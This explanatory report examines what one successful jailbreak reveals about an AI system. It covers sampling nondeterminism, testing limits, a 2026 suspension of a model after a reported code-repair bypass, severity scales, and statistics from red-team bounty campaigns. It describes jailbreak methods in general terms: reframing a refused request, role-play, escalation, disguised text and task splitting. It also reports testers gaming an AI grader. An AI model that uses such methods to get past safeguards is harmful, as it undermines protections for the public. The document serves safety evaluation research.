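# What one successful attack on an AI model shows about its behaviour, and what it does not

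## Red-teaming, breaks and the range of a model's behaviour

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make an artificial intelligence (AI) system misbehave. The name comes from war games, in which the US military used "red team" as early as the 1960s for the side that stood in for the Soviet Union, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a survey of the practice by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024). Computer security borrowed the term for staged attacks on a network, and AI developers borrowed it from computer security. The term has since become less precise. After a workshop with academics, officials and companies, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) reported that AI red-teaming had no established best practices, and that people still disagreed about what it means to "break" a model.

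In this report, a break is one observed case in which testers got a system to do something its safeguards should prevent. An exploit is the technique that produced the break. A jailbreak is an exploit that works through the input alone, without changing the model. Retraining a downloaded model until it stops refusing is therefore an exploit but not a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviours, while an ordinary one may unlock only one.

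Breaks are common enough that finding one is rarely surprising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states that developers are distributing models with biological and chemical capabilities behind safeguards that people can consistently bypass. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. How much one break matters is far less settled. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model for all users after a US government order that, by the company's account, rested on a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (ITPro, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*).

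It is hard to infer the rest of a system's behaviour space from one successful attack. The behaviour space is everything the system would do, and how often, across all the inputs and settings it could encounter.

### Why one question can get two answers

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network scores every token in its vocabulary. Software turns these scores into probabilities, draws the next token at random according to them, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This random draw, called sampling, is the usual reason a chatbot gives different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token.

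Models that run on a shared server can still give different outputs to the same prompt at temperature zero, although in theory that setting removes the randomness. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to changes in server load. The server handles requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many other requests it is receiving at that moment. A different batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding, and a rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

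A model samples the tokens of a refusal as it does those of any other output, so it can refuse a request on one run and not on the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four openly available models 20 times each, using five random seeds (the starting numbers for the sampling) at each of four temperatures. Another AI model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests received different labels on different runs. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers.

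These models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. Some of the variation also comes from the judge. At temperature zero, 5 to 12 percent of requests still changed label, and for one model Larsen attributes at least 9 of 81 such changes to inconsistent judging alone. Instability also varied by topic. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label, which was true of 89 percent of the requests about copyrighted material and none of the 15 about self-harm.

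A system that rarely complies with a request is still likely to comply at least once if someone asks enough times. Suppose it complies in 3 percent of runs, and each run is independent. A tester who asks once has a 97 percent chance of seeing a refusal, while a tester who asks 100 times has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.97^100) of seeing it comply at least once. The two testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system without either making a mistake.

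### The model and the system around it

The model is the trained network alone. Testers almost always attack a system, which is the model together with its settings, instructions, filters and tools. The instructions include text that the operator places before every conversation. The filters include safeguard classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Tools might be a web browser or a program that runs code. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) also counts monitoring, engineering staff and users as part of the system. It notes that a model that is safe alone can become dangerous once a developer connects it to tools.

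Two Anthropic products show how much a system's behaviour can differ from that of its underlying model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model. Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which Anthropic planned to offer to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, runs with some of those safeguards lifted. The same request can therefore get a strong answer from Mythos 5 and a weak one from Fable 5. "The model was broken" could mean that the network's training to refuse failed, or that a request was not passed to the weaker model when it should have been, and these problems need different fixes.

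A model's surroundings matter even more in agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as produce text. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents, describes an agent as a model, a harness (the control software around the model) and an environment, and treats safety as a property of the three combined.

To be usable, a report of a break needs to name at least the model's version, the modality and the configuration. Versions sometimes change without the people who rely on them knowing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that a company building on another firm's model may have no control over its updates, so it may not be running the configuration it certified. A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images or speech. A test with typed requests leaves out tone of voice and accent, which Wang and colleagues list among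 the features of speech that might get round a filter. Temperature is part of the configuration, and Larsen found that raising it from zero to one increased the share of requests with changing labels from 5.1 to 23.6 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with the same weights and requests.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

No one can test every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 (10^5) tokens, there are (10^5)^100, or 10^500, possible inputs of just 100 tokens, roughly a short paragraph. A machine testing a billion inputs every second for a billion years would test fewer than 10^26. Most of the 10^500 are gibberish, but if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10^100 inputs, and real conversations run much longer than a paragraph. Every test is therefore a sample, and its value depends on how the testers drew it and what they want to conclude.

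We can write p(x) for the probability that a particular system, in a fixed configuration, does something forbidden when given input x. People discussing red-teaming results tend to confuse four statements about p.

**A failure exists.** If the testers judged the output correctly, a break proves that the probability of failure, p(x), is greater than zero for some input x. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) separates whether a system can produce an output from how often it does. Read strictly, the claim that p(x) is above zero is nearly trivial, because under plain sampling every token, and so every possible text, has some probability above zero. A break is informative because testers reached it in the time they had, so p(x) was high enough to matter at an input that somebody could find.

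**The failure happens at a certain rate.** This rate is the average of p(x) over a distribution of inputs, so the claim means little without naming the distribution. Ordinary users and determined attackers produce different distributions. A red team looks for inputs where p(x) is high, so the inputs it finds are a poor guide to the average over anyone else's. According to Kaur, an observed harm rate depends jointly on the model, the procedure for drawing out harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is attacking and with what means) and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. The same caution applies to attack success rates, the share of harmful goals that an attack method achieves under a stated counting rule. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when these rates can serve as measurements of safety.

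**An exploit's range is the set of tasks on which it works.** An exploit that gets one forbidden answer may not get another. Range is independent of success rate. One exploit could work every time on a single task, while another could work one time in fifty on every task in a category. A claim that a jailbreak is universal is a claim about its range, and a single successful attack shows only that the exploit worked on one task.

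**No such failure exists.** This claim means that p(x) is zero, or below some tolerated level, for every x. A single break refutes the first version, and it refutes the second if p(x) at that input exceeds the tolerated level. A test that finds no break cannot by itself establish either version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low, since red teams often miss bugs, particularly when their access or resources are limited. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives a more formal version of this point. If a model's behaviour depends on a feature of the input that is rare in tests but common in actual use, tests that look only at inputs and outputs will reveal little about the risk in use, because they rarely include the feature that triggers the behaviour.

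### Dijkstra's remark, and where software differs

Computer scientists have long recognised that it is easier to show a failure than to rule one out. In the best-known statement of this, Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing a program can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 pairs (about 1.8 × 10^16), at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones it would perform, so all of them had to be right. A sample small enough to test might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing the circuit as a black box could not show that it was correct,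 and that one had to look at its structure instead.

The remark is slightly too strong. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, trying every one proves it correct. This works for small functions, but the 10^500 inputs above, though also finite, are far too many to try.

The comparison with software bugs is weaker for language models, which affects what a break can show. An ordinary program that gives a wrong answer will usually give it again on the same input, so a programmer can reproduce the bug. A language model may respond differently to the same input, so an attack that worked once may fail when repeated, and one that the model refused may later succeed.

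Dijkstra's multiplier also had a specification, because arithmetic determines the correct product. Wang and colleagues argue that no single definition of harmful behaviour fits every language model. A scene that suits a novelist's writing assistant, for example, may be out of place in a children's maths tutor. Someone therefore has to decide whether an output counts as a break, so for an AI model, even Dijkstra's claim that testing can show the presence of bugs depends on a judgement.

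The largest difference from ordinary software is that a model has no faulty line of code to repair. When a programmer traces a bug to a line, she learns which other inputs pass through it, and correcting the line corrects them all. One failure can therefore reveal a great deal about others. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* holds that arguments from an understanding of the components cannot fully apply to AI systems. Developers can respond to a break with more training or another filter, but they then have to test again to find out how far the change reached, because the break did not show them a cause from which to work out where else the system would fail.

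When testers with limited time make a system fail once, what can they conclude about how it behaves elsewhere, and what further evidence would they need to conclude more?

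## What a single break proves: the Fable 5 case

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict an AI model for the first time, because of a reported jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the jailbreak's seriousness is still disputed. Officials treated it as a threat to national security. Anthropic, which had built the model, called it minor. A security expert who had read the underlying report did not think it described a bypass at all. As far as the public record shows, all three were judging the same few outputs.

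### The suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. In the weeks before, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. But UK AISI did develop a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent, according to CNAS, which cites Anthropic's model card (its document describing Fable 5).

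Shortly after the release, a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have got useful information about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation from Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of these outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A separate claim led to the suspension, and officials cited the work of researchers at Amazon as the reason for their decision.

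Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June about its researchers' report. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

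Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. That explains why he would worry about a bypass, but it does not describe one.

On 26 June the government let a set of trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. In a second letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Reuters). In an August letter, senators still called the original national security concern "undisclosed" and complained that the two sides had negotiated the settlement out of public view (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model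 Access Letter*, 2026).

### What the Amazon researchers found

Most of what the public knows about the report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked for an opinion on it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic is not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Moussouris describes the work in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source programs with publicly catalogued flaws and added new code in which they had planted flaws. When they asked Fable 5 to review the code for security problems, it refused. When they asked it to repair the code instead, it complied, and they took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. But Kahn (2026) notes in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before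 it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses.

On 12 June, Anthropic described a demonstration that had identified a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published after two weeks of review with the government and Amazon, added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. This need not contradict Moussouris, since a script can test a patch by attempting the attack. The two accounts may be describing the same code, but calling it "a script that tests a patch" gives a very different impression from calling it "a demonstration of an exploit".

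Anthropic then tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were among those that could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models.

That comparison rests on Anthropic's word. An open letter from security professionals makes a similar claim about GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter, which had nearly 150 signatures within days, as Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports. But Moussouris writes that her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon report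 when they signed. They could speak about what current models do in general but could not confirm that those models matched Fable 5 on Amazon's examples.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's account of the government's tests, which is a company's summary of a government body's view. Anthropic writes that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Thomas and colleagues attribute the description of the new safeguards to Anthropic. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick announced the end of the controls and cited an evaluation of "diversion risks". Diversion means that a product reaches people the controls should exclude, which is a different matter from how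 well a safeguard resists attack.

The government side gave a more alarming account. It said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, Mythos, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Axios' sources spoke only of "portions" of Mythos. If the government's version were true, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would not answer the concern, because those models lack the full abilities of Mythos. The public evidence favours the narrower account. Moussouris had read the report and describes nothing like the government's version, and Stamos told Axios that Amazon was not claiming it could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and get back every security bug. But officials may have seen more than they published. On 18 June,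 four members of the House wrote to the Commerce Department asking for its technical evaluations, as Representative Liccardo's office announced in *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and had not needed to.

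The directive was also partly a response to Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. But a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. The suspension is therefore poor evidence of how serious the break was.

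### From one output to wider claims

If Anthropic and Moussouris describe the report accurately, the break proves that Fable 5, with the safeguards it had at release, could identify certain flaws and write one exploit demonstration when asked in a particular way. Even this narrow conclusion holds only if the output came from that system and was something the safeguards should have prevented.

Fable 5 hands some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that before the suspension even professional testers could not readily tell which model had answered. A screenshot of an alarming answer is therefore weak evidence about Fable 5. Anthropic's reply to Pliny said, in part, that some of the outputs had come from another source. In the Amazon case, however, Anthropic accepted that Fable 5 had answered.

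Whether the answer was a break is less clear. After the redeployment, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should and should not block. Repairing simple or already identified flaws is listed as benign and should be allowed. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is "low-risk dual use", and Anthropic blocks a large fraction of such requests as a precaution. Developing exploits is "high-risk dual use", which Anthropic expects to block. Read literally, the list makes the request for repairs legitimate, the flaw-finding it involved borderline, and the exploit demonstration something Fable 5 should refuse. Anthropic nevertheless describes the whole episode as routine defensive work. The exploit demonstration is the best candidate for a real break, but less is public about it than about the rest of the episode.

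Nobody can work out a failure rate from these accounts, because neither Anthropic nor Moussouris says how many attempts the researchers made or how often the request for repairs got past the safeguards. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of the effort needed to measure a failure rate. It studies four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories.

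The range of the exploit is almost as uncertain. It worked on flaws in several pieces of code, but all of these were the same kind of task. Anthropic called the exploit "narrow", which implies that it fails on other kinds of task. Success on one kind doesn't show whether an exploit is narrow or universal. To show that it is narrow, testers have to try it on other tasks, such as planning an intrusion into a network, and see it fail.

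Anthropic has better evidence on added harm, because it compared what an attacker could get from Fable 5 with what the same attacker could get elsewhere. If a freely available model finds the same flaws, the break gave the attacker nothing new. But the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which much weaker models could also find. It shows that Amazon's examples did not draw on Fable 5's special abilities, not what would have happened if someone had used the same technique on code whose flaws only a Mythos-level model can find. Testers could settle this by repeating the technique on such code.

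The break also does not show why it succeeded. The classifier may have mistaken the request for a harmless one, Anthropic may have decided in advance to allow requests for repairs, or the model's own refusal training may not have covered cases where finding the flaw was only a step towards fixing it. Moussouris thinks there is nothing to repair, and that any attempt to block the behaviour would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did retrain its classifier, and acknowledges that the new one flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which is roughly the drawback she had predicted.

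### When one counterexample is enough

There is a good case that the government did not need a rate, a range or a cause. The claim that nobody can bypass a safeguard covers every input, so one counterexample refutes it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier took the episode this way in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). He wrote that Fable 5 had guardrails to ensure that nobody could use it to create cyberattacks, and "that restriction was bypassed within days".

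Attackers also have an advantage over defenders, who have to stop every exploit, because an attacker needs only one and can keep using it until somebody notices. The system's average failure rate makes no difference to someone who already knows an input on which it fails. Amazon's technique was also easy, since it needed only an ordinary request. The underlying model was powerful, too. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 has the same hacking abilities as Mythos, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Officials who heard on a Thursday night that there was a way past the safeguards could not know how much it would let an attacker do. If Anthropic told them that the finding was isolated, it was making a claim about all the inputs that nobody had tried.

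Some outputs also do lasting damage after appearing once. If a model finds an unknown, critical flaw in software that runs on millions of computers, the attacker can keep that knowledge even if the attack on the model worked only once in a thousand attempts, or the developer blocked it the next day.

These are strong arguments, but they apply to different claims. Amazon's break refutes "Fable 5 cannot be bypassed", but Anthropic had not said that. It says it stated clearly at launch that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and UK AISI had already found a jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 paper by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, which extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. If his argument holds, no model is impossible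 to bypass, and one more bypass adds little to what was known.

Anthropic did claim that Fable 5 offers attackers no unique offensive abilities. A single output could refute that too, but only if other available models could not match it, and Anthropic says it found no such output in Amazon's report. One exploit is enough for an attacker only if it gives them something they cannot get more easily elsewhere. The flaws in the report were also already known or planted, so they were not the kind of discovery that does lasting damage by itself.

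The remaining argument is from ignorance, and it had real force on 12 June, when officials knew that a strong model's safeguards could be bypassed but not how widely. That was a reason to pause briefly and test the exploit, but not to conclude that the safeguards had failed in general. Anthropic objected that government recalls over every narrow jailbreak would halt almost all releases by the leading developers. CNAS recommends a standing process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variants of it, test it on models from across the industry, and match the response to the result. This process would have provided most of what was missing in June.

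### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how far they get past a boundary that it has deliberately drawn too wide. Its classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and what Anthropic calls the safety margin, a band of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Understanding AI reported that the question "What is protein?" sent its writer to the weaker model, though the same question later got a normal answer.

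A minor jailbreak gets the user an answer that the classifiers should have blocked, but that lies within the safety margin or sometimes in the ambiguous area beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them. On 30 June, Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor.

These categories combine two separate properties. "Minor" describes how harmful the output is, while "universal" describes how many tasks the exploit works on. An exploit that worked across the entire safety margin and nowhere else would be both minor and broad. An exploit's category also depends on what people have tried so far. Testers who use an exploit only on a harmless task will see harmless output and call the exploit minor until someone uses it on a harmful task. For a technique known from a single report,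 "minor so far" would be more accurate.

People use "universal" to mean different things. Anthropic calls an exploit universal if it unlocks one entire class of harmful behaviours, such as cyberattacks. CNAS gives the example of an early ChatGPT jailbreak that worked for hacking, weapons and sexual content. So two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether an exploit is universal.

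### A scale for severity

In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which it had worked on with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

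| Axis | What the assessor scores | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available models or tools can do the same, or an expert has to pick out the few useful outputs |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability, which scores 0 |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | The attacker needs many retries and skilled prompting |
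| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The sum of the scores gives an initial level. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor files the finding as CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the initial level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. One of several reasons the draft gives for raising it is a single output so severe that it requires a response by itself, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. Anthropic thereby accepts part of the case for taking one output seriously. The rule against lowering the level also suits the evidence from a break, because one output can establish only a minimum for how dangerous a jailbreak is.

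Capability gain depends on the date of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0, because every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else have changed. This does not conflict with the rule against lowering a score, because that rule limits the assessor's discretion within one assessment, and the example compares assessments made at different times.

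If one accepts Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, Amazon's finding scores CJS-0 however easy the technique is, because the assessor stops before scoring ease. The grade therefore depends on one axis, and in this case on a test that Anthropic ran on its own model. Resilient Cyber makes the general point that a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades will have the same credibility problem as software vendors who rate their own bugs. It would prefer to move the work to an industry body such as OWASP, a security organisation that already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's ambitions. It agrees that the Amazon jailbreak was minor at most, but admits that Techzine knows very little about the specifics.

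Resilient Cyber's other objection is that none of the four axes covers what the jailbroken model can reach. An exploit that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that controls a company's servers. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry has used for nearly two decades, has a similar gap, because it rates a flaw without regard to where the software runs or whether anyone is exploiting it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing its patching deadlines on CVSS. The axes CNAS proposed a few days before Anthropic's draft come somewhat closer to covering a model's reach, since one of them, "depth", measures whether a jailbreak carries over from a single exchange into a long autonomous task.

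A rival method, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, differs more fundamentally from Anthropic's scale. It scores a technique higher if it works on ten models than if it works on one, because more systems are exposed. On Anthropic's scale, the score falls if other models can already do what the jailbroken one does. Both approaches make sense, because 0DIN measures how much of the industry a technique threatens, while Anthropic measures how much worse off the world is because one particular model failed. Amazon's finding might look significant on 0DIN's measure and negligible on Anthropic's. Anthropic's page still presents the scale as an early draft.

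### What a block rate of over 99 percent covers

Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it stops the specific technique in over 99 percent of cases. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI independently verified this figure, but Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the safeguards and thought them very strong.

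Anthropic measured this rate on uses of the one technique it had trained the classifier to recognise, so a high rate is to be expected. The rate does not show how well the classifier would handle a different technique, or a tester who sees the block and changes approach. Anthropic does not say how many cases it tried, how much they varied, or who wrote them.

The distribution of the remaining failures, fewer than 1 percent, also matters. If each attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once. If the failures instead always occurred on the same few requests, most people would never get through however often they retried, while anyone who found one of those requests would succeed every time. The two cases have the same block rate but call for different defences.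 Anthropic adds that when the classifier misses, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker, which would make either case less serious.

Anthropic also doesn't give the rate of false alarms. It says only that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often, so nobody outside the company can judge how much harmless use the extra blocking prevents. The rate matters because a classifier that blocked every request about code would also stop Amazon's technique every time.

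Finally, blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which by Anthropic's own test can do everything that Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. So a 99 percent block rate on Fable 5 does not mean that attackers get 99 percent less help. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, attackers lose almost nothing, because the break gave them almost no help beyond what those models already offered.

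## How a time-limited search finds its break

A campaign is one complete adaptive attempt by a tester or team, in which each step depends on the last. Amazon's researchers ran a very short one when they got past Fable 5's refusal by rewording their request. Most campaigns run for hours or longer, and the break at the end depends on the testers' choices along the way as well as on the system.

### From a target to a first success

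Testers first choose a target behaviour, which largely decides what will count as a break. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty programme in which Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a Claude model behind safeguard classifiers. Anthropic was looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get detailed answers to all ten of its questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The software developer Simon Willison disliked this target because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps.

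Sharma and colleagues chose this target because a novice building a weapon needs help with nearly every step and cannot check the answers, so a technique that works only now and then is of little use. OpenAI similarly argues in its GPT-5.6 system card that a hacking attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and would take far more effort if each turn needed a new jailbreak. This reasoning suits long projects, but not cases where one answer is enough to cause harm. In the bounty, the same 113 reports could be counted as dozens of breaks or none, depending on the target. More than 30 got an answer to the easiest question with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but none got answers to all ten.

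Testers usually begin with techniques that have worked elsewhere. Participants in the bounty tried role-play, slow escalation over many turns, disguised text, and splitting a task into harmless-looking parts. Some also asked other language models for help. If an old technique works, the campaign may end there, and the testers learn nothing about less familiar techniques.

If the first attempts fail, the attacker can use the way they failed to choose the next ones. A flat refusal, a half-answer and a block by a filter each suggest something different to try. Participants in the bounty had unusually good guidance. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them and, for most of the programme, told them which of their answers had passed and let them resubmit once.

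Testers then put their remaining time into whatever has started to work. In the bounty, this was often a weakness in the grading. An AI judge compared each answer with a list of details that an unguarded model would give. In the most successful reports, testers mainly reworded questions until they looked harmless, or drew out very long answers that scored points through their length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. They conclude that attackers tend to target the weakest component, which here seemed to be the evaluation rather than the safeguards.

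The campaign ends at the first success or when time runs out. Anthropic paid for an answer once it was half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards, so participants had little reason to look for anything stronger. A team that stops at its first success doesn't find out how many other tasks the exploit works on, or whether it works a second time.

### Why a break is an extreme and not a sample

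Suppose a team spends its first hour trying 40 approaches once each. The system refuses 38 and gives half an answer to the other two. The team spends five more hours on 300 variations of those two, and one gets a full answer. The team reports that result because it is the best of the 340, so it is a poor guide to how the system handled the other 339, and an even poorer guide to how it handles ordinary users' requests.

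A search can also succeed by luck. If a team tries 300 variations once each, and each works on one run in 200, the team has about a 78 percent chance (1 − 0.995^300) of seeing at least one success. It would then credit the variation that happened to work, even though that variation would fail on about 199 of 200 replays.

The 38 abandoned approaches were barely tested. An approach that works on one run in 20 will be refused on its first try 95 percent of the time, so some of the 38 might be better than the one the team pursued. The team also didn't test languages that none of its members speak or kinds of conversation that none of them thought of, so its log contains no evidence of whether the system is strong or weak there.

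Even the failed attempts in a campaign are unusual inputs. Sharma and colleagues gave a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty to a model trained only to be helpful, not to refuse. Only about 16 percent got an answer that passed the grading, probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the classifiers. Such prompts resemble neither ordinary use nor plain requests for something harmful.

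### One break after six hours

Suppose a team breaks a system after exactly 6 hours and then stops. In the simplest model, the team finds breaks at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that the first break comes within t hours is then 1 − e^(−λt).

We can use this to find a 95 percent confidence interval, the range of rates that fit the result reasonably well. At the low end, breaks are so rare that a team would find one within 6 hours only 2.5 percent of the time. Solving 1 − e^(−6λ) = 0.025 gives λ = 0.0253/6, or one break per 237 hours. At the high end, breaks are so frequent that a team would go 6 hours without finding one only 2.5 percent of the time. Solving e^(−6λ) = 0.025 gives λ = 3.69/6, or one break per 1.6 hours.

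The two ends of the range differ by a factor of about 146. The result fits both a system that would withstand almost ten days of continuous attack on average and one that would usually fail within two hours, even though the obvious summary is "one break every six hours". The high end also depends on the stopping rule. If the team had planned to work for six hours whatever happened, and had found exactly one break, the high end would be 5.57/6 breaks per hour, or one break every 65 minutes.

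The rate is not constant, either. Testers may get faster as they learn, but they slow down once they have tried every public technique and have only the difficult work left. Teams also differ in skill, so the time one group of specialists took may not indicate how long another group, or a novice, would take. The interval allows only for chance, so the real uncertainty is wider.

### A clean result, then four breaks in two days

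After the bounty, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model in a week-long demonstration in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results. The two tests differed in several ways:

| | Bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
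| Participants | 405 invited, about 183 active | 339 |
| Duration | About two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Feedback | One resubmission after learning which answers had passed | An automatic grader throughout |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Outcome | No universal jailbreak | Four participants answered all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |

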